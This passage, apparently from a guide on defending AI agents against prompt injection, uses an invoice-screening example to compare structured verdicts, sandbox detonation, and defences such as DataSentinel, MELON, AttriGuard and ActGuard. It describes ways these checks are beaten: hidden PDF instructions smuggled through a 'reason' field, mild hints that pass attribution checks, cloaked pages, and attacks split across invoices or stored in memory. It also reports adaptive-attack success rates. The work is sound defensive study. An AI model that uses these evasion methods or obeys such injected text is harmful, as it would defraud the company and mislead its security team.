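A *schema* is a formal list of the fields an answer must contain and the values each field may take. The assessor's verdict on an invoice has two fields, and its schema looks like this:

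- **risk_level:** an integer from 1 to 5.
- **category:** one of the eight fixed categories, from *nothing found* to *could not assess*.

The controller accepts an answer only if it has exactly these two fields, each with a permitted value. The company writes every word the agent can receive, and the assessor can only choose among them.

The last category gives the assessor a way to report failure. Without it, an assessor that can't open an encrypted PDF might return "nothing found". If the answer is missing or malformed, the controller can return level 3, "could not assess". It shouldn't tell the agent what was wrong with the answer, because software often quotes a rejected value in its error message. An error such as "invalid category", followed by whatever the hijacked model wrote, would carry the attacker's text into the agent's context, which is the sort of bug Willison worried about.

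The schema lets the assessor report only one category, but the invoice from the hijacked mailbox is both a payment fraud and an attempt to instruct an agent. The company could tell the assessor to choose whichever is more dangerous to the reader, here "instructions aimed at an agent", and to set the risk level for the invoice as a whole. At level 4, the invoice goes unread to the security team, who should know that it may have problems the category doesn't name. A separate yes-or-no field for each danger would let the assessor report both, but the company would have many more possible verdicts to test and plan for.

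The same approach can help the agent after the verdict. An agent that has given up its payment tool, or would rather not open the invoice at all, can ask a quarantined model to extract the details in a second step, separate from the assessment:

| Detail | Permitted form | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | A name from the company's own list, or "not listed" | The name |
| Total | A number from 0 to 50,000 | The number |
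| Due date | A date | The date |
| Invoice number | Text | An opaque variable |
| Bank account | Text | An opaque variable, and whether it matches the supplier's record |

Ordinary code in the controller can do the matching in the last row, so the quarantined model never needs to see the company's supplier records. An attacker might make the model report the supplier's genuine account number instead of the one printed on the invoice. The check would then pass, but the money would still go to the genuine supplier if the payment tool uses the account number stored in those records. The invoice total has no such protection, so an attacker could still inflate it and cause an overpayment. Large amounts therefore need another check.

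### The trouble with a "reason" field

Adding a third field, *reason*, in which the assessor explains its verdict in a sentence or two, undoes the protection that the other two fields provide. The field seems an obvious improvement because anyone who receives a bare "level 4" is likely to ask why.

Suppose the attacker uses the hidden text in the PDF to instruct the assessor to return level 1, the category "nothing found", and a reason stating that the invoice is genuine and that the agent should forward the original to a certain address before paying. If the assessor complies, the controller accepts the answer because the level is an integer in range, the category is on the list and the reason is a string, as the schema requires. The controller then passes all three to the agent, which can forward messages and make payments. The attacker's instruction now looks like advice from the company's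 own security service, and the agent may well trust it more than it would have trusted the same line in an email.

Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested how often injected content survives this kind of transfer. They used OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, and emails from a public prompt-injection contest, all written to make an assistant send an unauthorised message. From 22,899 distinct attacks, they kept the 649 that succeeded against a single agent running on gpt-5-mini. They then divided the work between a reader agent, which couldn't send email, and an actor agent, which could send email but saw only the reader's summary. The summary was a structured object with fields for the sender, subject, body summary and action items.

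None of the 649 attacks succeeded against the full design. Two (0.31%) succeeded without the structured format and 92 (14.18%) succeeded with the format but only one agent, so most of the protection came from separating the two agents. Injected content still reached the summaries in 63.7% of cases. The two text fields are an obvious route for it, and an attacker can easily supply entries for a field for "action items".

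Cheng and Tsao argue that the content arrived without the persuasive framing that had made it work, and the zero result supports this explanation for these attacks. But contestants wrote the attacks for other systems, and none was designed to survive one agent summarising it for another. Cheng and Tsao acknowledge that they didn't test attacks designed for their own system. An attacker who knew the schema would write directly for the summary field. When most of the hostile content already gets through, safety depends on the actor agent ignoring it, and a restricted answer was meant to avoid relying on that.

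A short length limit wouldn't solve the problem. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a coding agent could read untrusted documentation as a strictly formatted list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters, and they think an injection would be unlikely to survive. Willison (2025) wonders whether that is safe in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a blog post named after their paper. His example is run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance, a 29-character name that refers to a command for deleting files. "Forward to" and a short email address would also fit.

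The assessor can explain a verdict in safer ways. The schema could list reason codes, such as "text invisible to a human reader" or "bank details differ from earlier invoices", for which the company has written full sentences in advance. The assessor could also return a page and line number, as the bug-fixing agent did, so that the security team can find the suspicious passage in an isolated viewer. If a reason has to be in the assessor's own words, it can go into an opaque variable, which the agent passes to the security team without reading. The team should treat that reason as something the attacker may have written.

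## Running the input in a sandbox and watching what happens

Instead of relying on an isolated model's assessment of an invoice, an assessor can open the invoice in a sandbox and watch what happens. Malware analysts do this with suspicious files and call it *detonation*. To test whether a text hijacks language models, the assessor can similarly give it to a disposable model and watch whether the model keeps to its task.

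### Detonating a file

Suppose an invoice arrives as an Excel file containing macros. To detonate it, an assessor typically does the following:

1. It starts a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running inside a real one, and copies the file onto it. The virtual machine can't reach the company's network, and its internet connection is filtered or faked.
2. It switches on monitoring software, which records the requests that programs make to the operating system, for example to write a file, start another program or contact a server.
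3. It opens the file and imitates a user. A script moves the mouse, scrolls and clicks buttons such as "Enable Content", because some malware does nothing until somebody does.
4. It lets the file run for a fixed time, often a few minutes, then stops the virtual machine and restores it to a clean saved state.
5. It compiles a report of what the file did.
6. It applies rules or a trained classifier to the report to reach a verdict. A spreadsheet that starts a command-line program and downloads a second program is very probably malware, since an invoice has no reason to do either.

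The US standards agency NIST lists detonation chambers as control SC-44 in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. *NIST 800-53 SC-44*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, covers their use for email attachments, suspicious programs and web addresses. A chamber is meant to identify malicious code quickly and make it less likely to reach users. NIST describes decoys, by contrast, as components designed for attackers to target, so that defenders can detect, deflect and analyse the attacks.

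Microsoft's Safe Attachments is a widely available detonation service. After an ordinary malware scan, it opens each attachment in a virtual environment, which typically takes up to 15 minutes. Under the default setting, the recipient gets the email only after the scan. If the service finds a threat, it quarantines the message and blocks future copies. Under another setting, Dynamic Delivery, the email's body arrives immediately with a placeholder for each attachment. The recipient can open an attachment once the service has found it safe, and until then can preview most PDFs and Office documents in a safe mode.

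Dynamic Delivery would be a poor choice for an AI agent, even though its placeholder resembles an opaque variable, because an injection in the body of the email would reach the agent before detonation had finished. The preview would also expose the agent to injections, since a safe mode that stops macros still displays the text.

Some files never get a proper test. Dynamic Delivery can't replace attachments in encrypted messages, and if a recipient forwards the email to someone without a Safe Attachments policy, the attachment arrives unscanned. A sandbox can't open a password-protected file without the password, though Microsoft checks such files against a list of known passwords if they are shared through SharePoint, OneDrive or Teams. Scans can also fail or time out. *Safe attachments*, a settings guide from the Australian Signals Directorate, has administrators redirect messages to a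 chosen address when this happens, as they would if the scan had detected a threat. The invoice assessor's "could not assess" category serves the same purpose.

### What a sandbox misses

The time limit matters less than one might expect. In *Does Every Second Count?*, Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues (2021) measured how malware's behaviour in a sandbox develops over time. Most samples ran for less than two minutes or more than ten, but 98% of the code blocks they executed ran in the first two minutes. A classifier trained on the recordings was also most accurate with that two-minute window. However, the 98% figure doesn't account for code that never ran during the test because the sample detected the sandbox or was waiting for a particular date.

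Malware can look for signs that it is on a virtual machine or that nobody is using the computer, or wait until the test is likely to be over. In *A Systematical and Longitudinal Study of Evasive Behaviors in Windows Malware*, Galloro, Polino and colleagues (2022) catalogued 92 evasive techniques and looked for them in 45,375 samples from 2010 to 2019. Evasive samples became only 12% more common over the decade, but their techniques changed a great deal. Some techniques also appear in legitimate Windows programs, so finding one doesn't prove that a program is malicious. Defenders respond by making the virtual machine look as if someone uses it or by moving its clock forward, and attackers then look for other signs.

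Fred Cohen proved in *Computer Viruses* (1987) that no detector can classify every program correctly. Suppose a procedure D always correctly decides whether a program is a virus. Someone could then write a program that runs D on itself, spreads if D classifies it as "not a virus", and does nothing if D classifies it as "virus". Either classification is wrong, so D cannot exist.

The proof rules out only a procedure that is right about every possible program. D could still be right about nearly every file that a company receives. It could also catch every virus while raising false alarms, as a rule that blocks all macros does for macro viruses. Cohen's result also doesn't apply to whether a file contacts a server within five minutes on a particular machine, which anyone can check by running it there for that long. A sandbox runs this narrower test, and its reliability depends on whether the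 file behaves as it would on the reader's computer.

### Giving a model a password to repeat

For prompt injection, a disposable model takes the place of the virtual machine. In the simplest test, called a *known-answer test*, the assessor invents a secret random password, asks the model to repeat it once while ignoring the text that follows, and appends the input. If the password is missing from the reply, the input has probably diverted the model from its task. The test doesn't require anyone to define what an injection looks like.

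In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) describe two weaknesses of the basic test. An ordinary model sometimes fails to repeat the password after reading harmless text, and sometimes repeats it despite an injection that would hijack the application's own model. They therefore trained the test model to be more vulnerable to injections than usual, so that an injection would be more likely to stop it from repeating the password.

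The training method alternates between an attacking step and a defending step. The attacking step searches for text that makes the application's model follow an injection while the test model still repeats the password. The defending step adjusts the test model so that it stops repeating the password on those attacks but still repeats it on clean inputs. Each round starts from the improved test model, so the attacking step has to find new attacks.

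Liu and colleagues evaluated the resulting test on 35,700 contaminated inputs, made with nine existing attacks. Its false-alarm rate was close to zero in every experiment, and it missed at most 7% of the inputs made with any one attack. The basic test had false-alarm rates of up to 10% and missed up to 21% of attacks that used automatically optimised text.

These results did not carry over well to agents. When another team later tried DataSentinel on AgentDojo, the simulated office environments described earlier, the attack success rate fell only from 16.9% to 14.0% with one model and from 15.5% to 11.8% with another. This may be partly because Liu and colleagues had trained and tested mainly on short language tasks such as spam detection and grammar correction, while an AgentDojo attack is an instruction to use a tool, often written to look like part of the user's normal work.

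The test also has trouble when an attacker wants the application to do its usual job but get the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that misleading data can be enough to cause this, without any instruction in the input. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which tested defences with attacks designed to beat them, bypassed DataSentinel by redefining the terms of a classification task while leaving its output format unchanged. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) identifies a structural flaw in known-answer tests and reports a handwritten attack that reliably evades them without access to the model's internals. It concludes that further training can't easily fix the flaw.

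For an invoice assessor, losing the password would still be good evidence of an injection. Keeping it would be only weak evidence of safety.

### Re-running the agent

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a test closer to the agent's real work, comparing what the agent does with and without the user's request. If the agent forwards an invoice in both cases, the instruction to forward it probably came from the invoice.

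At each step, MELON runs the agent normally and also runs a second copy that sees only the content tools have returned so far and a neutral request. This request replaces the user's and might be to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. MELON stores every tool call the copy proposes and blocks any call from the agent that closely resembles a stored one. It keeps calls from earlier steps because the copy, with no user task to do, obeys an injection immediately, while the agent may do some of the user's work first.

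On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, MELON cut the average attack success rate from 16.1% to 0.24%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 68% of its tasks with MELON and 80% without it. The false-alarm rate was 9.28%, or nine cases. In all nine, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues regard these as real risks, since anyone who can edit the list controls the agent. That seems fair, but the agent would still refuse to follow a list the user had written.

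*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) runs a second copy of the agent that keeps the user's request but receives a weakened version of the outside content. An auxiliary model rewrites code-like structures as ordinary sentences and commands as descriptions. For example, "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says the report should be sent. A stronger setting also removes persuasive reasons. If the agent proposes a tool call and the second copy doesn't, AttriGuard attributes the call to the force of the outside text and blocks it.

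To keep the comparison fair, the second copy receives the agent's actual history of actions, so that an early difference in planning doesn't grow with every step. For the same reason, if both copies choose the same tool but write slightly different arguments, another model judges whether the agent's version still fits the user's request. The agent works from the original text because weakening the text also damages useful details. In a test with GPT-4.1-mini and no attacks, an agent that worked only from weakened text completed 62% of its tasks, compared with 71% for the full AttriGuard design.

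He and colleagues compared the three methods on the same benchmark. They also sampled 61 cases and gave an automated attacker information about the defence and up to 200 attempts at each case.

| Defence | Standard attacks, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Standard attacks, Llama 3.3 70B | Adaptive attacks, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Time per task, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 15.5% | not tested | 11.5 s |
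| DataSentinel | 14.0% | 11.8% | not tested | 25.8 s |
| MELON | 0.3% | 10.5% | 82.0% | 16.6 s |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 0% | 6.6% | 32.4 s |

The comparison comes from AttriGuard's designers, but *The Attacker Moves Second* also found MELON weak against adaptive attacks. An automated search that used no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B, by finding injections that happened to work only in the run with the real request. Once the attacker knew the design, the search quickly produced injections designed to work only in that run.

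MELON's mathematical guarantee does not cover an injection that stays inactive without the user's real request. Zhu and colleagues show that if the comparison is averaged over *n* neutral requests, the chance of missing an attack is at most exp(−2*n*(μ − θ)²), where μ is the average similarity between the two runs' actions under attack and θ is the alarm threshold. With 100 requests, μ = 0.7 and θ = 0.5, this is about 0.03%. But the formula applies only while μ is above θ, and this kind of injection pushes μ below it. Adding more neutral requests then makes a miss more likely.

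The four adaptive attacks that beat AttriGuard on Gemini all tried to get the agent to visit a particular website. An agent looking for information might reasonably do that anyway, so the attacker could replace the command with a mild hint that more details were available there. The hint survived the weakening because it was already mild. Raising the limit to 500 attempts produced no further successes.

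Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, found a different problem with AttriGuard. They built 24 pairs of actions that used the same tool, one authorised by the user and one not. AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of the authorised actions and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Its later review was stricter with unauthorised actions, but calls that exactly matched one from the second copy skipped that review. These included 57.5% of unauthorised calls and 29.2% of authorised ones.

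AttriGuard still helped in complete runs. On 14 tasks with outside text that contradicted the user, the unauthorised result occurred in 24.3% of runs without the defence and 2.9% with it. The agent went back to what the user wanted in 12 of 13 cases after AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised action, but in none of the nine cases where it blocked an authorised one. Ahad and colleagues also found that, in the version they tested, a block by AttriGuard could cause the software to skip the usual check on the next group of tool calls.

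MELON and AttriGuard inspect an agent that has already read the input, so they limit the consequences of exposure but don't prevent the exposure itself. An assessor could adapt either method by running both copies beforehand with imitation tools and returning only a verdict, so that the company's real agent never sees an input judged dangerous. The published figures may not hold exactly for this setup, because the test would reach the step where an attack takes effect only if the imitation tools returned convincing results.

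### Testing files and testing models

Bad behaviour is easier to recognise in a file than in an agent. An invoice that starts a command-line program is clearly malicious, but an agent that sends an email or makes a payment may be doing its job. The assessor therefore needs a reference to compare the agent with. Dongol defines this reference as the same plan under the same safeguards, carried out by a model that never obeys outside text. An attack counts as a leak only if it reveals something that the reference could not also have revealed. Suppose Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An email that commands the agent to send the calendar reveals nothing extra, since a genuine request would have worked too, but an email that also gets the agent to send a private reset code reveals more than the reference could. Dongol's method uses a proof that covers every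 case within its assumptions, instead of sampling runs, but it requires an agent whose plan is fixed before it reads anything untrusted. It also doesn't cover actions that do harm without leaking data.

Practical tests have to approximate that reference, and dependence on outside text is an imperfect guide. Ahad and colleagues considered a user who asks an agent to pay Alice. If the agent looks up Alice's account number with a legitimate tool, the payment depends on outside data but is still what the user wanted. They measured that dependence with a score modelled on *CausalArmor* (2026), another defence of this kind. In all 24 cases, moving a necessary detail from the user's request to a legitimate tool result made the action look more like an attack. On average, this move changed the score more than switching to an unauthorised action did.

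If a user asks an accounts-payable agent to pay an invoice and a criminal has changed the bank details, MELON's second copy doesn't have the request to pay, so it probably proposes no matching payment. AttriGuard's second copy reads the same false account number in gentler language. Neither comparison is likely to catch the fraud. Both methods also focus on tool calls, but 73% of the 66 missed attacks that Zhu and colleagues analysed did harm through the agent's written answer, for example by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase.

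**Randomness** affects sandbox tests of models more than tests of most files. He and colleagues used the settings that make a model's answers most repeatable, but still saw occasional differences between runs, which cause false alarms, particularly in long tasks. If each tool call had a 1% chance of a false alarm, a task with 18 calls would have about a 17% chance of at least one. AttriGuard reduced Llama 3.3 70B's completion rate by roughly 20% on AgentDojo's travel tasks, which need up to 18 calls.

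Randomness also lets attacks through. Suppose an injection hijacks a model with probability *p* at each reading, and *n* disposable copies read it before the agent does. The attack succeeds only if the injection fails on every copy and then hijacks the agent, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*)^*n*. With one test reading, an attacker does best with an injection that works half the time, and gets through 25% of the time. With ten, the best choice of *p* is 1/11, and the attacker gets through about 3.5% of the time. More readings would help, as long as they are independent and the copies are as easy to hijack as the agent.

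**Likeness to the real target** decides whether that last condition holds. If an injection works on the agent but never on the copies, even a thousand test readings won't reveal it. An assessor has an advantage over a malware sandbox because a program can examine the machine it runs on, whereas an injection can depend only on what is in the model's context, which the assessor controls. A copy with the agent's own model, instructions, task and tool descriptions would leave few differences for an injection to exploit.

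A close copy of the agent may have confidential records in its context, so it must not be able to send anything out, and the report of its behaviour must not reach the reader as free text. DataSentinel instead uses a small, deliberately vulnerable model. This should catch many injections that the agent would have resisted, but a small model might not decode hidden characters that a stronger model can read.

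For a single input, the model tests are **cheaper and faster** than detonation. Detonating an attachment can take many minutes, whereas AttriGuard added about 21 seconds to an average task on Gemini 2.5 Flash. MELON roughly doubles the number of model calls but can run the extra calls in parallel with the originals. *CausalArmor* reduces computation by running its heavier steps only when a lighter check detects a threat. Detonation makes up some of the difference when a company receives the same file many times, since one verdict can cover every copy. A verdict that depends on the user's request and the agent's tools is harder to reuse.

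### Content shown only to some readers

A website can send different pages to different visitors. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes a site that recognises AI agents by their browser attributes, automation software and network characteristics. The site shows people a harmless page and sends agents one that looks identical but contains hidden instructions. Websites have long used the same trick, known as cloaking, on search engines.

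A site could also recognise an assessor, for instance because the request comes from a security company's address, and send it a clean version. Giving the agent the stored copy, as recommended earlier, prevents the site from sending the agent a hostile version, but the clean one may lack something the agent needs.

A person who double-checks a verdict can be misled in the same way. Suppose the assessor returns level 4 for a supplier's payment page, and a clerk opens the address in an ordinary browser to see why. The page looks fine, so the clerk overrules a correct verdict. The security team should examine the stored copy in an isolated viewer, along with the text the agent would have received from it. To check whether the site is cloaking, they can fetch the page again under several identities and compare the results. Advertisements and personalised content will produce many innocent differences,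 so a mismatch alone shouldn't count as an attack.

### Attacks in pieces and attacks that wait

An injection can take effect well after the agent reads it. *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful if the agent carries out the attacker's action at any later step. For example, one invoice might introduce a false "supplier policy" and another, a week later, refer to it. Each would look harmless on its own. A disposable model that reads only the second invoice may do nothing unusual, because it hasn't read the policy.

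The assessor can test each new input together with the outside content already in the agent's context. MELON does this within a task by giving its second copy everything the tools have returned so far. Checking only the start of a task would take less computation but could miss later attacks. In one experiment in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), 12 successful injections, or 67% of the total, came at the first tool call. Re-running only that call would have left the other third undetected.

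Finding the responsible text is harder than noticing that something is wrong. An obvious method is to remove one passage at a time and check whether the agent's decision changes. This fails if an attacker has included the same instruction twice, because removing either copy changes nothing, so Wang and colleagues merge nearly identical passages before testing them. An injection can also span two adjacent passages, only one of which has a measurable effect alone, so they include the neighbours of any suspicious passage in the next check.

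ActGuard uses this search to audit the agent before each action. It compares the agent's choice of tool with a short list predicted one step earlier, looks for outside text that explains any unexpected choice, and traces where details such as addresses came from. A separate model then decides whether the text is malicious. If it is, ActGuard hides that passage and lets the agent choose again. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer tasks than AgentDojo's, ActGuard reduced attack success from 51.1% to 2.1% and roughly doubled the time per task, from 54 to 106 seconds. Because it checks just before the agent acts, it can respond to a delayed attack after an assessor that judges inputs on arrival would have finished.

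Memory can extend the delay across tasks. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) describes an instruction stored in an agent's long-term memory that caused the agent to disclose information after a series of other tool calls. Dongol's analysis shows that taking tools away for one session may not be enough. Removing them before the agent reads anything untrusted can stop an injection from calling them, but if the injection can also change stored data, it can overwrite a value that the agent later sends out as part of its own plan.

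Agents sometimes save a record of how they completed a task so that they can reuse the method, and an attacker may corrupt that record. *ExpGuard* (2026) replays tasks in advance, once with the original record and once with a neutralised version, and uses the differences to train a risk predictor. When an agent later retrieves a record, the predictor assesses it before reuse, without another replay. This saves time, but it relies on corrupted records in use resembling the ones in training.

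The invoice agent can avoid much of the problem by starting each invoice with an empty context and saving only values that fit a fixed schema to memory. A false policy in Monday's invoice would then no longer be in its context when Friday's invoice arrived. If the company wants the agent to keep free text from suppliers, the controller should store that text under an opaque variable and request a new verdict before each time the agent reads it, based on the agent's current task and tools.

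## How accurate the verdict is and how the input can manipulate it

Every assessment method will produce some wrong verdicts. Some will be mistakes on ordinary mail, and a company can estimate how common these are by testing the assessor on past messages. Attackers will cause others deliberately, and past messages are a poor guide to how often that will happen.

### How a detector produces a score

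A *detector* is a model that recognises hostile text. Developers typically take a small language model, train it further on harmless text and known attacks, and have it output a number. Software raises an alarm if the number exceeds a chosen threshold. Three of the four detectors that *The Attacker Moves Second* tested work this way: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard. The fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary.

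A *guard model* is a language model that answers a question about a text, such as whether it is safe. Before a language model chooses its next word, it gives every candidate word a number, and software can turn these numbers into a score. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard formula, exp(*u*) / (exp(*u*) + exp(*s*)), where *u* is the number the model gives to "unsafe" and *s* is the number it gives to "safe". The score is 0.5 when the two numbers are equal and 0.88 when *u* is 2 higher than *s*.

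Ant Group's *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes guard models with two modes. In the slower mode, the model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which helps with later audits. In the faster mode, a small classifier scores the model's internal representation of the text in about 50 milliseconds. Developers can cover a new risk by training another small classifier, without changing the model. An invoice assessor could use the fast mode on every invoice and the slow mode on any that look doubtful.

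### Probability, severity and confidence

An invoice's score of 0.9 could be the probability that the invoice is an attack, the severity of the harm it would do, or the assessor's confidence in its own judgement. The reader needs to know which, because each calls for a different response.

A score works as a probability if it is *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that about 90 of every 100 inputs that score 0.9 turn out to be hostile. The guard-model formula always gives a number between 0 and 1, but it doesn't guarantee calibration. Scores that are calibrated on one mixture of inputs can be badly wrong on another. Suppose the scores were calibrated on a test set in which half the inputs were hostile, so a score of 0.9 meant odds of nine to one. In a mailbox where one email in 1,000 is hostile, the same score means odds of 9 to 999, or a probability slightly under 1%. An email would need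 a score of 0.999 to be as likely to be hostile as not.

Severity is the damage an attack would do if it worked. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Anthropic's deputy security chief, Clinton (2026), estimates it by multiplying the scope of a compromise (one file or the whole organisation) by its seriousness (anything from an annoyance to a true incident). An advert with a clumsy hidden instruction may be almost certainly hostile but harmless to an agent that can only write drafts. An email changing a supplier's bank details might have a 5% chance of being fraudulent, but if $50,000 is at stake, the expected loss is $2,500. The email therefore deserves more attention than the advert, even though it is less likely to be hostile.

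Ding and colleagues built FlexGuard, which rates the severity of content from 0 to 100, in five bands from benign to extreme. Each platform chooses its own threshold. They also tested existing guard models on 4,000 examples under strict, moderate and loose definitions of "unsafe", using F1, which combines the share of unsafe items a model flags with the share of flagged items that are actually unsafe. Qwen3Guard's F1 on user prompts was 19.2% lower under the loose definition than the strict one, even though the team had chosen a new threshold for each. A likely reason is that a model trained only to separate safe from unsafe content isn't taught to rank unsafe items by severity.

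Severity is also partly a matter of opinion. Human reviewers agreed with a language model's proposed labels for 69.9% of the prompts and 63.2% of the responses in these examples. The examples concerned content such as violence and hate speech, and hostile invoices might be easier or harder to rate.

Confidence depends on how much evidence the assessor had. An assessor might give a newsletter and an encrypted PDF the same one-in-1,000 chance of being hostile, even though it read all of the newsletter and none of the PDF. The invoice schema accounts for unread content with its "could not assess" category. Asking a guard model to rate its own confidence is less reliable, because the input can influence that rating too.

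The schema's risk level runs from "no sign of danger" to "almost certainly hostile", so it is a rough probability. The controller can account for severity by applying a stricter cut-off when the reader can make payments. It gets the list of the reader's tools from the company's own settings, which an attacker's invoice can't change.

### Why most alarms can be false

The *base rate* is the share of inputs that are hostile. Suppose it is one in 1,000, and a detector catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless inputs. A million inputs then give these results:

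| | Hostile | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 9% of the alarms point to real attacks. The detector is still informative, since an alarm raises the chance of an attack from 0.1% to almost 9%, and without an alarm, it falls to about one in 20,000. But a security team that spent five minutes on each alarm would need more than 900 hours to check them all. If the agent discarded every flagged invoice, it would lose about ten legitimate ones for each attack it stopped.

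Catching more attacks would barely help, because a detector that caught all 1,000 would still raise 9,990 false alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the detector in the example would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.095%, less than a tenth of its actual rate. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) note in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* that detectors need an extremely low false-alarm rate to be effective, and that many existing ones don't perform well enough.

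This is easy to overlook in published results. All the SingGuard models scored an F1 of at least 94% on test sets made for them, but 46% of the queries in the larger set were hostile. If a model caught 94% of attacks and 94% of its alarms were real, its false-alarm rate would be about 5.2%. At that rate, fewer than 2% of its alarms in the million-email example would be real. On a separate test adapted from five public benchmarks, the largest model scored 91.29%, and the same calculation gives a false-alarm rate of about 18%. The actual rates may differ, because many combinations of missed attacks and false alarms produce the same F1. For several of the benchmarks, the team also extracted the injected text from its surroundings, which probably makes an attack easier to spot than if it were one line in a long invoice.

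A detector screening a mailbox needs a false-alarm rate close to zero, which DataSentinel, the password test, achieved in its designers' experiments. Confirming such a low rate takes many harmless examples. If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* harmless inputs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence), so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless inputs with no false alarms. MELON's nine false alarms came from only 97 harmless tasks.

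A company can also increase the share of alarms that are real by using the detector where attacks are more common. For example, ordinary code can pick out emails that change a supplier's bank details by comparing account numbers with the supplier records. If one in ten of those emails were fraudulent and the detector performed equally well on them, 91% of its alarms would be real.

### Attackers who adapt

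These calculations assume that the detector keeps catching 95% of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested twelve defences against attackers who adapted to each one, and most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. The originally reported attack success rates for most of the defences were near zero. Against one defence, 2% of a benchmark's standard attacks succeeded, compared with 96% of the adapted attacks.

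The four detectors did little better. An automated search succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. If a detector caught only 10% of attacks, the million-email example would produce 100 true alarms and 9,990 false ones. An invoice that raised no alarm would have about a one-in-1,100 chance of being hostile, only slightly lower than if nobody had checked it.

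Many of the successful injections didn't look hostile. A short note about company procedure may be genuine or an attack, depending on who wrote it and what the user asked for, and a detector can't tell which from the note alone. Flagging all such notes would also flag many legitimate business emails. Training a detector on known attacks has a related weakness, because an attacker can write something unlike any of them.

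The search also received the detector's score after each attempt, which indicated when it was getting closer. The attacker in the invoice example has a harder task because they never see the verdict, but they could practise on a downloaded copy of a public detector. People can also succeed with less feedback. More than 500 people took part in a competition that accompanied the study, and on a selected set of scenarios and defences they collectively succeeded every time, compared with 69% of the time for the automated search.

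System cards, the safety reports AI companies publish with new models, show the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. Their figures measure how often an attack takes over an agent, which matters here because the agent has to resist any attack that the verdict misses. The fixed test is the Gray Swan benchmark mentioned earlier, with about 1,800 attacks that had worked on several models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a success rate of 0.1% on the first attempt and 1.0% within 15 attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 8.5% within 15 attempts, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The safeguards differed, so the two companies' figures aren't strictly comparable.

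The results of a fixed test depend on which attacks it includes. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a 2.0% success rate within 15 attempts for attacks on Claude Opus 5. By September the rate was 4.8%, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports. The later test also allowed safety classifiers to pass some requests to an older model, though this didn't seem to make attacks easier.

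OpenAI's internal tests use attacks from GPT-Red, an automated attacker. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of attacks that came directly from a user and 3.77% of those hidden in outside content. GPT-6 Astra failed against 0.21% of the hidden attacks. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red's approach to train its models, so Astra may resist these attacks better than it would resist attacks from other sources.

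Anthropic's coding tests used a Gray Swan attacker called Shade, which improves through practice. Gray Swan trained the first version on 40 scenarios and then gave it 200 attempts at each. It trained the second version for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic also measured the effect of its injection probes, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded with the models' extended thinking on.

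| Model | First attacker, no probes | First attacker, probes | Second attacker, no probes | Second attacker, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 looked secure against the first attacker but was almost defenceless against the second. The probes helped a lot, but against every model the second attacker still succeeded at least once in 35 or more of the 40 scenarios.

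Anthropic considers this test much easier for the attacker than real conditions, since the attacker had trained on the same scenarios used in the test. Real attackers usually don't know the exact setup they are attacking, and repeated attempts may get them noticed. This objection is reasonable for an agent that a company builds for itself, but weaker for a widely sold invoice agent, because an attacker can buy the product and practise on it in private.

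Every successful attack on Fable 5.1 by the second Shade attacker came through Opus 4.8, an older model that took over when a separate classifier detected possible cybersecurity misuse. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A company that sends doubtful inputs to a different reader should therefore check that this reader is at least as hard to hijack as the original one. Otherwise, an attacker could get an input flagged on purpose to reach the weaker reader.

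Repeated attempts increase the danger. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, working through a graphical interface without safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly succeed, so some situations must have been much harder to attack than others. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. Anthropic called even a 1% success rate a meaningful risk when describing its browser extension.

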